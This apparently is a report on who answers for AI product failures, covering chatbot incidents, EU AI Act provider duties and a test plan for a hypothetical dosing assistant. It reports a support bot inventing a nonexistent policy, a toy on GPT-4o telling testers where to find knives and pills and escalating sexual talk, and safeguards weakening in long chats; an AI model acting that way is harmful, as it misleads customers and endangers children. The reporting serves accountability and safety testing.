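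The new feature is the most likely cause, but at least one warning, and perhaps two, came before the failure that made the news. In October 2022 the director of another eating disorders organisation complained that Tessa was recommending "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. Cass's founder said those words came from the prewritten answers, and Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written them. If the founder was right, faulty text was also to blame, which makes this the closest of these cases to a corpus problem. The founder also mentioned an earlier complaint about a generated answer, which Cass said it had dealt with right away. NEDA and Cass both apologised. No model provider took part in the public argument, and WYSU does not identify the model behind the new feature.

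In April 2025, customers of the coding assistant Cursor found that switching devices logged them out. Those who contacted support received an email signed "Sam", which described a limit of one device per subscription as a "core security feature", eWeek reports. There was no such limit, and Sam was an AI bot. A bug that affected slow connections had caused the logouts. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that developers spread the story online and some cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company behind Cursor, apologised on Reddit. The company also announced refunds and began labelling replies written by AI, according to Particle.news' *Cursor AI's Support Bot Hallucination Leads to User Cancellations*.

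The company was still investigating the logouts when the bot replied, so its support documents probably contained no explanation to retrieve. Language models often invent an answer in that situation. The company could have had the bot pass unexplained faults to a person, or had staff check replies before customers received them. Goldman does not name the model or describe any testing, so we cannot tell whether a different model would have replied that the cause was unknown.

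### A general model in a children's toy

Kumma is a $99 teddy bear with a speaker inside, made by the Singapore company FoloToy. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, and owners could switch it to other models. FoloToy added a character suited to children and some limits on what the bear would discuss, but does not seem to have added specialist knowledge. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested Kumma and two other AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report by the US consumer group PIRG. Using GPT-4o, Kumma told the researchers where to find knives, pills and matches. In conversations of ten minutes or more, it discussed in increasingly graphic detail a sexual topic they had raised, and introduced other sexual topics itself. When they switched it to a model from the French company Mistral, it explained step by step how to light a match.

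The base model and the adaptation both seem to have contributed. OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and it did not allow children under 13 to use its models. But Kumma gave out dangerous information with models from two different companies, which suggests that FoloToy's own limits were weak. The two other toys refused or deflected far more questions, and one of them also seems to have relied partly on OpenAI. Murray and colleagues could not establish exactly which models those toys used, so this comparison is rough.

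Before the report came out, OpenAI told PIRG that its policies require companies using its models to keep minors safe. Afterwards, it suspended FoloToy for violating those policies, as OPB's *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) reports. FoloToy told PIRG that it had halted sales for a safety audit, but AFP found the bear, now running on a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, still available on FoloToy's website. The audit lasted a week. PIRG said FoloToy had made changes to the toy afterwards, according to The National (2025).

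It is unclear whether the suspension worked. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that when FoloToy resumed sales, its customers could choose OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1. OpenAI later told PIRG that FoloToy still had no access. Landymore suggests in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that FoloToy may have lied about the model or opened an account under another name.

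When PIRG's researchers signed up as developers in 2026, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how they would use its models and whether the product was for minors. The researchers then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. A model provider can therefore forbid a use in its policies without knowing that a customer is selling a product for that use.

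### A doctor enters patient records

In the cases so far, users were asking reasonable questions, or researchers were deliberately testing the product. A health case from November 2026 arose instead from how a professional used a tool. *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (ICT&health, 2026) reports that a US healthcare organisation blocked an AI tool for clinical decisions when it found that a physician had entered details from over 100 patients' records. A better corpus or a safer model would not have prevented the problem, because the concern was patient data. The organisation was best placed to prevent it, by deciding which tools staff could use and what information they could enter, but it acted only after the physician had entered the data.

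### Where the fault probably lay

| Case | Likely location of the fault | Main reason for thinking so | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada, 2022 | Adaptation or prewritten text | The linked webpage was correct | Airline paid C$812.02 |
| MyCity, 2023–2026 | Adaptation | Answers contradicted city law, despite a corpus of city web pages | City spent about $500,000–600,000 |
| Tessa, 2023 | Adaptation | Cass added generated answers after the experts' tests | NEDA lost the chatbot it was promoting |
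| Cursor, 2025 | Adaptation and supervision | The bot answered without the facts, and nobody checked | Refunds and cancellations |
| Kumma, 2025 | Base model and adaptation | Safeguards weakened in long conversations, and similar toys did better | FoloToy lost sales and OpenAI suspended it |
| Google AI Overviews, 2026 | Base model or adaptation | The cited sources did not support the claims | Court held Google liable |
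| Clinical tool, 2026 | Supervision of use | A physician entered patient data | Organisation lost use of the tool |

The adaptation gets most of the blame in these cases partly by elimination. When the documents look right and the same kind of model works elsewhere, outsiders tend to conclude that the company connected the two badly. The model may have caused some of these failures, but none of the public accounts describes a test of the model outside the product. None of these cases shows a clear fault in the documents, but such faults aren't necessarily rare. An outdated dose in a formulary would look like an ordinary clerical error, and a journalist might never connect it with AI.

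### Does the downstream company always pay?

In the documented cases, the reported costs fell on the organization that deployed the chatbot, though this doesn't show that the downstream company always pays. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) comes close to that broader claim, reporting that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for what their chatbots make up. Air Canada had to compensate a customer, Cursor's maker announced refunds, and New York spent public money on a chatbot it later scrapped. Where another company supplied the model, no report mentions the supplier paying anything. Microsoft helped its customer improve the product, and OpenAI suspended its customer.

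The Munich ruling doesn't fit that conclusion, because Google trains its own models and the court still held it liable. In both rulings, a company had presented the answer to the public as its own. The downstream company usually does this, but so does a model provider that sells directly to the public. OpenAI, for example, faces a lawsuit over ChatGPT's advice about a pulmonary embolism (Bonk, 2026, *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT health advice that almost killed a pastor*).

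Neither ruling decided how a model provider and a downstream company should share a loss. Moffatt filed a claim only against Air Canada. If another company had supplied the chatbot, a contract might have let the airline recover the money from it, though recovering C$812 would rarely be worth the legal fees. If the claim were over a serious injury, every company in the chain would have a reason to blame the others.

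It isn't obvious which organisation should count as the downstream company in Tessa's case. Cass changed the chatbot, and NEDA promoted it to the people it was meant to help. The two disagreed about what their contract allowed, and no court settled the question.

The people harmed may also receive no compensation. Anyone who followed Tessa's diet advice could have become more ill without knowing the advice came from an untested feature. If an employer kept workers' tips because the MyCity chatbot said it was legal, the workers lost money because of a conversation they never saw. None of the reports identifies such a worker, but nobody would have had much reason to look for one.

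### How cases come to light

Each of the failures that involved a wrong answer became public because someone recognised the error and publicised it. Moffatt kept a screenshot and pursued the claim for over a year. Maxwell knew enough about eating disorders to see the danger in ordinary diet tips. Reporters tested MyCity, which wrongly said that landlords could refuse housing vouchers. A landlord who was pleased with that answer would not have complained. A consumer group tested Kumma.

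Collections of incidents have the same bias. The MyCity entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, is based on press articles. Errors inside a hospital or bank are less likely to reach the press, since staff may correct them and confidentiality may keep them private. Better reporting channels are only now appearing. ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

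Systematic testing can find failures that no one has reported. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a study of a generative AI tool connected to patients' health records. Doctors found the tool easy to use, but it regularly invented clinical details and ignored most of the records. This is a test result rather than a documented injury, so it does not belong among the cases above, but it suggests that news reports may miss many errors in health care, where errors could do the most damage.

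Seven cases also cannot show how often products fail, because nobody knows how many of the thousands of other organisations using these models had similar problems. Companies often settle claims confidentially, and they have the most reason to do so when the injury is serious and the evidence is bad for them. The public record may therefore underrepresent large payments compared with small refunds and embarrassing answers, and some of the missing payments may have come from model providers.

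Even when a case becomes public, the evidence of its cause may be gone. Asking the question again is a poor substitute for the original record because the answer may change. Reporters twice asked MyCity a reader's question in the same words, and both answers differed sharply from the one the reader had received. Logs would be better evidence, but companies may delete them before anyone asks. Moffatt's screenshot proved what Air Canada's chatbot had said, but not why it said it. Moffatt sent it to the airline 86 days after the conversation, by which time logs kept for OpenAI's default 30 days would have been deleted.

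## Who can test the finished product, and what must the model provider disclose?

Reporters found MyCity's mistakes by typing in questions that any business owner might ask, and the city could have done the same before launch. The company that assembles a finished product is mainly responsible for testing it, because the product doesn't exist until that company connects the model to its documents. But it can't do all the testing alone, because the model provider and the organisation using the product each know things it doesn't.

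### What each party can see

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, observe that each party in an AI supply chain can usually see and control only the parts it manages, so typically nobody can see all of them. For the dosing assistant, the division looks roughly like this, if the software company reaches the model through the provider's interface:

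| Party | Can see | Is best placed to test | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, training data, its own test results | The general model, and differences between versions | Formularies, the retriever, patients |
| Software company | Instructions, retriever, pharmacists' notes, fetched passages | The finished product with each hospital's formulary | Weights and training data |
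| Hospital | Patients, staff, what doctors did with an answer | The product in daily use | Why the product gave that answer |

Researchers trace a failure to its source by swapping one part of the product while keeping the others fixed, which only the software company can do. The hospital is the only party that can find out whether a doctor followed a wrong answer.

*Governance-as-Code* (2026) similarly divides the documentation required under the EU AI Act. According to the paper, a company building on someone else's model must document the layers it controls, such as fine-tuning data and the retrieval corpus, but can mostly rely on the provider's documents for the model itself. A small software company couldn't describe the web pages used to train a foundation model because it has never seen them.

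### What a health benchmark leaves out

Model providers test for medical knowledge. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, has a model reply to 5,000 realistic health conversations and grades each reply against criteria written by 262 physicians. It is a better test than a multiple-choice exam because a reply can lose points for leaving out a warning or failing to ask about symptoms. A company choosing between two models for the dosing assistant should compare their scores.

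The score is an average of points earned, though, so a model could gain points for clear explanations and still sometimes give a lethal dose. The benchmark also can't test one hospital's retriever. It can't show that the formulary lists two methotrexate schedules, that doctors at this hospital type "MTX" and leave out the diagnosis, or that the night shift has no pharmacist to check the answer. Kim and colleagues found that a standard retriever can make the same model's medical answers worse, and a score for the model alone wouldn't reflect that.

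A study of politics, rather than medicine, offers some direct evidence that a model's general reputation is a poor guide to its local knowledge. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models on whether German parties had agreed with, disagreed with or been neutral on various proposals, and checked the answers against 4,788 official positions. OpenAI's small GPT-4o Mini tied for first place with 67.1% correct, ahead of the larger GPT-4o at 62.4%, and European models did no better than foreign ones. Larger models did better on average, so size was still some guide. But even the top models got about a third of the answers wrong, and a German ministry would have learned that only by testing them on German questions.

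### What the model provider must hand over

The software company could test more efficiently if it knew where the model tends to fail. Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act entitles it to some information if the model counts as a general-purpose AI model (GPAI model), the Act's category for foundation models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the model provider must give companies that intend to build the model into their systems enough information to understand its "capabilities and limitations" and to meet their own duties under the Act. That information must also include at least everything listed in Annex XII.

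The list in the European Commission's *Annex XII* is fairly basic. It covers the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can be built into, and its usage policy, release date, licence, architecture and number of parameters. It also covers the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the tools needed for integration, and the type, origin and curation of the training and testing data. It doesn't include test results, so the software company would learn the longest formulary passage the model can accept, but not necessarily how often the model misreads a dose table.

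Article 53(1)(a) does include test results in the fuller technical documentation that a provider keeps for the authorities. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises GPAI models, can request this documentation, and national authorities can request it through the Office. So a regulator examining a product may know more about the model inside it than the company that built the product does.

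The difference is easiest to see in the *Model Documentation Form*, a template that comes with the EU's Code of Practice for GPAI models. It has tick boxes for who receives each item:

| Item | Downstream company | AI Office, on request |
|---|---|---|
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes |
| Types and sources of training data | Yes | Yes |
| Fields, regions and languages the data covers | No | Yes |
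| Steps taken to detect bias in the data | No | Yes |
| Training methods and the reasons for them | No | Yes |
| Number of parameters | A range | A more exact figure |
| Test results | Not in the form | Not in the form, but Article 53(1)(a) requires them |

The third row is odd because the form gives healthcare, science and law as examples of fields the training data might cover, but the list of recipients doesn't include a company building a medical product.

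Model providers that sign the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) promise to answer a downstream company's requests for further information it needs to understand the model or comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. The software company could ask whether the provider has tested the model on dose tables, and what it found. The provider may still withhold trade secrets, and it will have no results to share if it never ran such a test. The Code is also voluntary. The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta isn't listed, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that haven't signed the transparency chapter must comply with Article 53 in some other way, but they haven't promised to answer within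 14 days.

Article 53 exempts many downloadable models from these rules. The exemption covers models released under a free and open-source licence, with their weights and certain other information made public, unless they pose "systemic risk", a category for the most powerful models. A company that downloads an exempt model can test it more deeply than any customer of a closed model can, but it can't demand an Annex XII file.

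According to its guidance, the European Commission enforces these duties, including through fines, from 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The guidance also states that providers must supply the downstream documentation proactively and keep it up to date, so the software company shouldn't have to ask for the basic file.

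*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) argues that all this leaves downstream companies responsible for showing that their products comply, but without the evidence to do so. The paper turns the Act's technical requirements into 488 questions for companies that build hiring tools. One question asks whether the company can see the whole computation behind a candidate's score, including the parts performed by another firm's model. A company using a closed model has to answer no. The Act also expects the two companies to agree in writing on information and assistance, but the AI Office had not yet published the template terms it is supposed to recommend. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a legal analysis of the same provisions, found a significant number of unclear and contradictory points in them.

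The criticism is fair, but of the missing information, a list of known failures would be much more useful than the provider's reasons for choosing one training method over another. The company could test for each failure on the list, whereas knowing those reasons would hardly help a pharmacist predict a wrong dose. Article 53's general wording about "limitations" arguably already covers such a list, though Annex XII doesn't mention one.

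### What providers actually publish

Model providers usually publish their test results in a system card or model card, a document that accompanies a new release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they had disclosed about their main models, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Some of the drop is probably due to harder questions, since only nine of the 100 indicators were the same as the year before. But some companies had also stopped disclosing information they used to share.

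Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do. Only AI21 Labs and IBM provided the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat those tests, and no company adequately disclosed how much of the test material was also in the training data. A model trained on the test questions may do well on them and badly on a new patient. Only four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about capabilities than risks because good capability results help sell a model, while risk results might help someone sue.

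In spring 2026, Dalerci and colleagues scored 39 models on 21 questions based on the Model Documentation Form. The scores ranged from 18 to 38 points out of 42. Providers described their models' basic properties and access conditions well, but disclosed little about safeguards for training data or efforts to reduce bias. Signatories of the Code scored only slightly higher than other providers, mostly because they gave more guidance on intended use and deployment.

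Both studies counted only public information, but Article 53(1)(b) allows a provider to send its file to customers privately. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a provider broke the law, and paying customers may know more than these researchers did. Anyone choosing a model before signing a contract still has little to go on beyond the public documents. *MÖVE* (2026), a longer paper from Dalerci's team, says that poor documentation shifts the burden of assessing risk from the provider to the institution that adopts the model.

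### A test plan for the dosing assistant

The software company can first test the retriever alone. Pharmacists write a few hundred questions and mark the passage in each hospital's formulary that contains the answer. The company counts how often the retriever fetches that passage and how many irrelevant ones it fetches as well. The questions should include drugs with more than one schedule, such as methotrexate, and one test formulary should include last year's edition alongside the new one. A computer can score the results, so the company can repeat the test whenever a hospital edits a document.

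Testers next check faithfulness, meaning whether the answer agrees with the passages the model received. They bypass the retriever and give the model the right passage, then a wrong one, then none. When the model has the right passage, a pharmacist checks the answer's drug, dose, unit and frequency against it. When the passage is wrong or missing, the assistant should reply that it can't find the answer. A faithful answer can still be harmful, because an assistant that correctly copies an outdated dose will pass this test.

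By testing these two steps separately, the company can see which one to spend money on improving. Suppose the retriever finds the right passage 95% of the time and the model reports it correctly 98% of the time. If a wrong passage always leads to a wrong answer, the assistant will be right about 93% of the time (0.95 × 0.98). A perfect model would raise that to 95%, while a perfect retriever would raise it to 98%.

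An expert needs to write some of the test questions, because the danger isn't obvious to anyone else. A pharmacist would ask about methotrexate without naming the disease, to see whether the assistant asks which one it is. Other questions might involve a patient with failing kidneys, a child's weight in pounds instead of kilograms, or a patient already taking trimethoprim, a common antibiotic that is dangerous with methotrexate. Before seeing the results, the company should decide which errors would stop the launch, because afterward it will be tempted to explain bad results away.

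The company should then put all these questions to the unmodified model and have pharmacists grade both sets of answers without knowing which is which. If the unmodified model recommends a weekly dose and the assistant wrongly recommends a daily one, something the company added caused the error. If the unmodified model does just as well overall, the hospital may question whether the assistant is worth paying for. Because training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, the company should also run a standard test of harmful requests on both versions.

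None of this shows how doctors will use the product, so the hospital needs a supervised trial. For the first few weeks, the assistant could answer doctors' real questions without showing them the answers, while a pharmacist compared those answers with what the doctors prescribed. After that, doctors could see the answers, but a pharmacist would approve each one before anyone acted on it. The trial would show which abbreviations doctors use, which details they leave out, and whether they open the source or just copy the number. It might also catch misuse, such as a doctor pasting in patients' records.

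After launch, the hospital and the company have to keep checking the product's answers. Staff need a simple way to report a wrong answer, and pharmacists should review a random sample, because doctors can report only the errors they notice. The sample can easily miss rare errors. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a pharmacist who reviews 300 answers a month has about a 26% chance of seeing a dangerous one that month. The company should therefore add automatic alerts for specific dangers, such as any answer that contains both "methotrexate" and "daily", and keep its logs long enough to investigate the answers that trigger them.

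### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose pharmacists check 300 answers and find no dangerous errors. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The clean result is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%, or around 100 dangerous answers in 10,000 uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 tests can't establish that. Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives a rough estimate of this upper limit.

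| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Expected failures in 10,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A single failure in 300 tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%. Few small companies can pay pharmacists to check 30,000 answers, so testing before launch can't by itself show that a lethal error is very rare. This is the main statistical argument for having a pharmacist approve answers and for monitoring after launch.

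The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and representative, and both assumptions can easily be wrong. Thirty questions phrased in ten ways each are not 300 independent tests, because a model that gets one phrasing wrong will probably get others wrong too. The result also isn't independent if the company keeps adjusting its instructions until the model passes all 300 tests, so the company needs a fresh set of questions for the final test.

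A representative sample may also miss the most dangerous subject. If one question in 200 concerns methotrexate, there is a 22% chance that 300 randomly chosen questions include none about it. The pharmacists' dangerous questions cover such subjects, but they are harder than normal use, so the failure rate on them can't be used to estimate the failure rate in the hospital. The company needs both sets and should report their results separately.

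### When the model changes after testing

All these results apply only to the combination of model, instructions, retriever and formulary that was tested. If the provider replaces the model, the 300 clean tests no longer cover the product in use. Where a provider offers fixed versions, the company can request the one it tested until the provider retires it. All 13 companies in the Transparency Index published a log of changes, but six, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, disclosed no protocol for numbering and retiring versions. This makes it harder for customers to be sure which version they are using.

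*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* treats updates to another firm's model as a risk that the downstream company must plan for. It suggests version control, a fallback and monitoring for unusual answers. Before switching, the software company should rerun its tests and compare the results question by question. The old and new models might each fail six questions out of 300, but if the new failures include the methotrexate question, the switch could be unsafe despite the equal scores. The company can also run the new model alongside the old one for a few weeks without showing users its answers. Where the assistant is a medical device, regulators in some countries can approve a plan for such changes in advance.

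A downloaded model changes only when the company changes it, which is an advantage for a product that took months to test, but the company doesn't automatically get the developer's corrections. The product can still change, because every edit to a formulary alters what the model receives. Most edits need only the automatic retrieval test and a few test questions about the affected drugs. A new format for the dose tables also needs the faithfulness test.

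Signatories of the Code must update their documentation when they release a new version of a model and keep the old documentation for ten years after the model went on the market. This would help someone investigating an old injury. But neither Article 53 nor the Code's transparency chapter obliges a provider to keep the old model running. Once a provider has retired a closed model, a patient's lawyers might obtain its description, but their experts could no longer test it with the doctor's question.

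### Failures that spread between components

Neumann and Singh think that evaluators mostly test either the foundation model by itself or the finished application from the outside, and so overlook cascades, in which one component's output changes what the next one does. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." The software fetches the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another firm's tool then classifies the case as a crisis, and the language model writes a reply suited to a crisis. The employer ends up with a formal report about ordinary stress, even though each component may have done roughly what its maker intended.

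The example is hypothetical, and the paper doesn't measure how common such failures are. But in An and colleagues' experiments, safe documents led models to give unsafe answers, which is the same kind of effect on a smaller scale.

A test of the whole product includes the interactions between its parts. If the dosing assistant recommends daily methotrexate for arthritis, the pharmacist will notice, whatever the cause. Neumann and Singh accept that outside testing reveals the outcome, but point out that it doesn't explain the cause. The outcome may be enough to decide whether to launch, but an explanation is necessary when someone has to fix the fault or when two companies disagree about which of them caused it.

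Testing every combination is rarely practical. A company with 20 hospitals, two models and three sets of instructions has 120 versions of its product, and running 300 tests on each would give pharmacists 36,000 answers to check. AI agents that choose their own tools make this harder, because they may handle the next request in a way that nobody has tested. An open model lets testers inspect part of the product, but the software around it may still be closed.

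It is more realistic to test the combinations that hospitals use and record what passes between the parts. The software company can log the doctor's question, the fetched passages, the full set of instructions and the final answer, and those logs would have been enough to explain the methotrexate error. It can't log what happens on the model provider's side, where a filter or a change in how the provider runs the model could also affect the answer. For that, it depends on the provider's records and willingness to share them.

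## When does the EU AI Act make the downstream company answerable for a high-risk system?

Under the EU AI Act, a company becomes answerable for a high-risk AI system, the most heavily regulated class the Act permits, if it launches such a system under its own name, repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use, or changes a high-risk system in a way the original provider hadn't planned for. Uploading a corpus doesn't by itself make a company answerable, and a company can do any of these three things without uploading documents.

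### Which products are high-risk

Under Article 6 (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), a system can be high-risk on either of two grounds. The first is that it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by a product safety law listed in Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before launch. The second is that its use is listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement.

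Recommending drug doses isn't on the Annex III list, so the dosing assistant can be high-risk only through product law. Whether it is high-risk depends on how medical device law classifies it. We assume for now that device law requires an outside assessment.

Annex III does cover recruitment. Suppose another company sells employers an assistant that compares CVs with a job description and the employer's hiring guide, then ranks the applicants. Article 6(3) exempts some systems with uses listed in Annex III if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only prepare material for a human assessment. A tool that converts CVs into a single file format might qualify. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and profiling includes automatically evaluating how well someone is likely to perform at work. The assistant almost certainly does this when it ranks applicants.

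### Building a system on someone else's model

The software company behind the dosing assistant and the company that sells the recruitment assistant are both providers under the ordinary definition in Article 3(3), even if neither has modified another company's product in a legally significant way.

A system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, whether or not the company added a corpus. If the recruitment company had written only a system prompt telling a model to rank applicants, it would still be the provider of a high-risk system. A chatbot about expenses wouldn't be high-risk, even if the company had uploaded a thousand pages of travel rules to build it. The Act defines the intended purpose by the provider's instructions, technical documents, and sales materials and statements, so a sales presentation can affect a product's legal status.

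The type of added knowledge matters more for the provider's duties. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters". The pharmacists' notes, which the software company used for fine-tuning, meet that definition. The formulary doesn't seem to, because retrieval only places its passages in the model's input. It fits better as "input data", the data from which a system produces its output.

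This is an odd result, since most of the doses come from the formulary. The software company can't ignore the formulary's quality, though. Article 9 requires it to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, and an outdated dose table is an obvious one. (Fine-tuning can also make a company the provider of a new model, under a separate test based on computing power.)

### Turning a finished assistant to a high-risk purpose

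Under Article 25(1)(c), a company takes on the provider's duties if it changes the intended purpose of a finished AI system in a way that makes the system high-risk. The rule expressly includes general-purpose assistants.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), applies this rule to recruitment. A company licenses a general chat assistant and sends it a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt. The assistant returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. In Schnurr's view, the company has become the provider of a high-risk system because it gave the assistant a new purpose, even though it made no technical change to it.

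The Act's high-risk duties therefore wouldn't apply to an employer that uploaded its hiring guide to a general assistant so that managers could ask about interview rules. If the employer had the assistant rank applicants against the guide, it would probably become a provider of a high-risk system.

Ordinary office use is harder to classify. In another of Schnurr's examples, an employer gives all its staff a general assistant. The HR department ranks candidates by hand, but some of its staff use the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr considers it unclear whether this makes the employer a provider. The same doubt arises when university teachers use an assistant to write sample solutions and then mark students' answers against them by hand. The CV summaries look like the preparatory work that Article 6(3) exempts, but a systematic comparison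 of candidates comes close to evaluating them.

The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider intends, so it is unclear how a customer can change it. A recruiter who ignores the instructions once may just be misusing the product, and the Act defines foreseeable misuse separately. An employer that writes the new use into its hiring procedure has a much weaker case for calling it misuse. An AI agent with access to a company's systems might also start screening applicants as a step towards some broader goal, although nobody chose that purpose. Schnurr doubts that Article 25(1)(c) suits such cases.

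### Changing a system that is already high-risk

Under Article 25(1)(b), a company also becomes a provider if it makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after launch that the original provider did not foresee or plan in its conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

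Whether adding a new corpus is a substantial modification therefore depends largely on what the original provider planned. Suppose the software company designed the dosing assistant so that hospitals could load their own formularies, and its assessment covered how to check and test each formulary. A hospital that follows those steps is using the product as planned and remains a deployer. But if a children's hospital loads cancer protocols into an assistant assessed only for adults with arthritis, it has probably made a substantial modification, because it has changed the assistant's purpose and nobody has shown that the assistant is accurate for these patients.

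Schnurr's main example is a retailer that buys a high-risk system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department later feeds the system performance reviews and attendance records so that it can assess existing staff for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. These changes would probably amount to a substantial modification if the vendor hadn't planned for them. Schnurr also describes smaller changes that are harder to judge:

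- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies.
- It retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts performance between demographic groups.
- It lowers the score needed for the shortlist, using settings the vendor provided.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version.

The first three could make the retailer a provider if they crossed the threshold. If the fourth did, the vendor would have to carry out a new conformity assessment of its own product. Under a rule of thumb from the Commission's *Blue Guide* on product law, which Schnurr cites, a change is substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. The *Blue Guide* doesn't require the company to repeat tests on parts of the product that the change doesn't affect.

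The original provider partly controls where this threshold lies, because it decides how many future changes its assessment covers. Covering more changes costs the provider more but lets customers adapt the product. If the assessment is narrow, many of the customers' changes count as unplanned, and the customers have to pay for reassessment. Before buying the dosing assistant, a hospital should ask exactly which kinds of document it can add under the assessment.

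Schnurr argues that routine updates should generally stay outside the rule, but suggests that regulators could require a periodic check on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one. A formulary that a hospital edits every week would suit such a check. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or contributed to the CERRE paper series, and such companies would benefit from a narrow reading of the rule. Still, the Act's own definition of "substantial modification" excludes changes that the provider planned and assessed.

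Planned changes can still cause harm when several systems depend on each other. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that score to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. An update makes the first system more accurate but changes what its scores mean, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. The update may not count as a substantial modification of either system, and the Act doesn't make clear who should reassess the combination.

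A company can also become a provider without changing the system. Under Article 25(1)(a), a hospital that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market takes on the provider's duties, although a contract can allocate them differently.

### What a provider must do that a deployer need not

A hospital or employer that becomes a provider takes on far more obligations. Article 26 gives deployers duties too, but these mostly concern using a system that another company has already tested and documented.

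| Subject | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer of a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and testing | Manage risks throughout the system's life, and test it before launch | Use it according to the instructions |
| Data | Meet quality standards for training and testing data | Keep input data relevant and representative, where it controls them |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
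| Documents | Write technical documentation and keep it for ten years, run a quality management system, declare conformity and apply the CE mark | No equivalent file |
| Logs | Keep those under its control for at least six months | Keep those under its control for at least six months |
| Faults | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that doesn't comply | Monitor the system, stop using it if it may present a risk, and report serious incidents |
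| People affected | Reduce risks to health, safety and rights through design | Inform workers, and tell people when an Annex III system helps make decisions about them |

The testing duty can be demanding. Article 9 requires the provider to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, and it leaves the provider to set the numbers in advance. If the software company decides that at most one dosing answer in 10,000 may be dangerous, 300 tests without a dangerous answer are far too few to show that the system meets that threshold.

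The input-data duty matters most for retrieval. If the formulary counts as input data, a hospital that controls it must keep it relevant to the assistant's purpose. Leaving last year's dose tables in the corpus could put the hospital in breach even though it never became a provider. The software company might also be in breach if it foresaw duplicate formularies and did nothing about them.

The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which is long enough to cover a complaint made as late as Jake Moffatt's to Air Canada. But the requirement applies only to logs under a party's control, so the software company can't assume its model provider will keep the records it needs.

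Some duties depend on the type of user or system. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using most Annex III systems. A city that screens job applicants would have to do this, but an ordinary retailer wouldn't. Employers must tell applicants that they are using the recruitment assistant. The corresponding rule doesn't require a hospital to tell patients about the dosing assistant, because the assistant isn't an Annex III system. Small providers can use a simplified form for their technical documentation, but their systems must meet the same safety requirements.

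### What the original provider owes the new one

When a customer becomes the provider under Article 25(1), the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system. The customer must then show that a product it didn't build complies with the Act. Article 25(2) already required the original provider to cooperate, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act, spells out what this includes where relevant:

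- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system meets a provider's obligations
- the system's known limitations and failure modes
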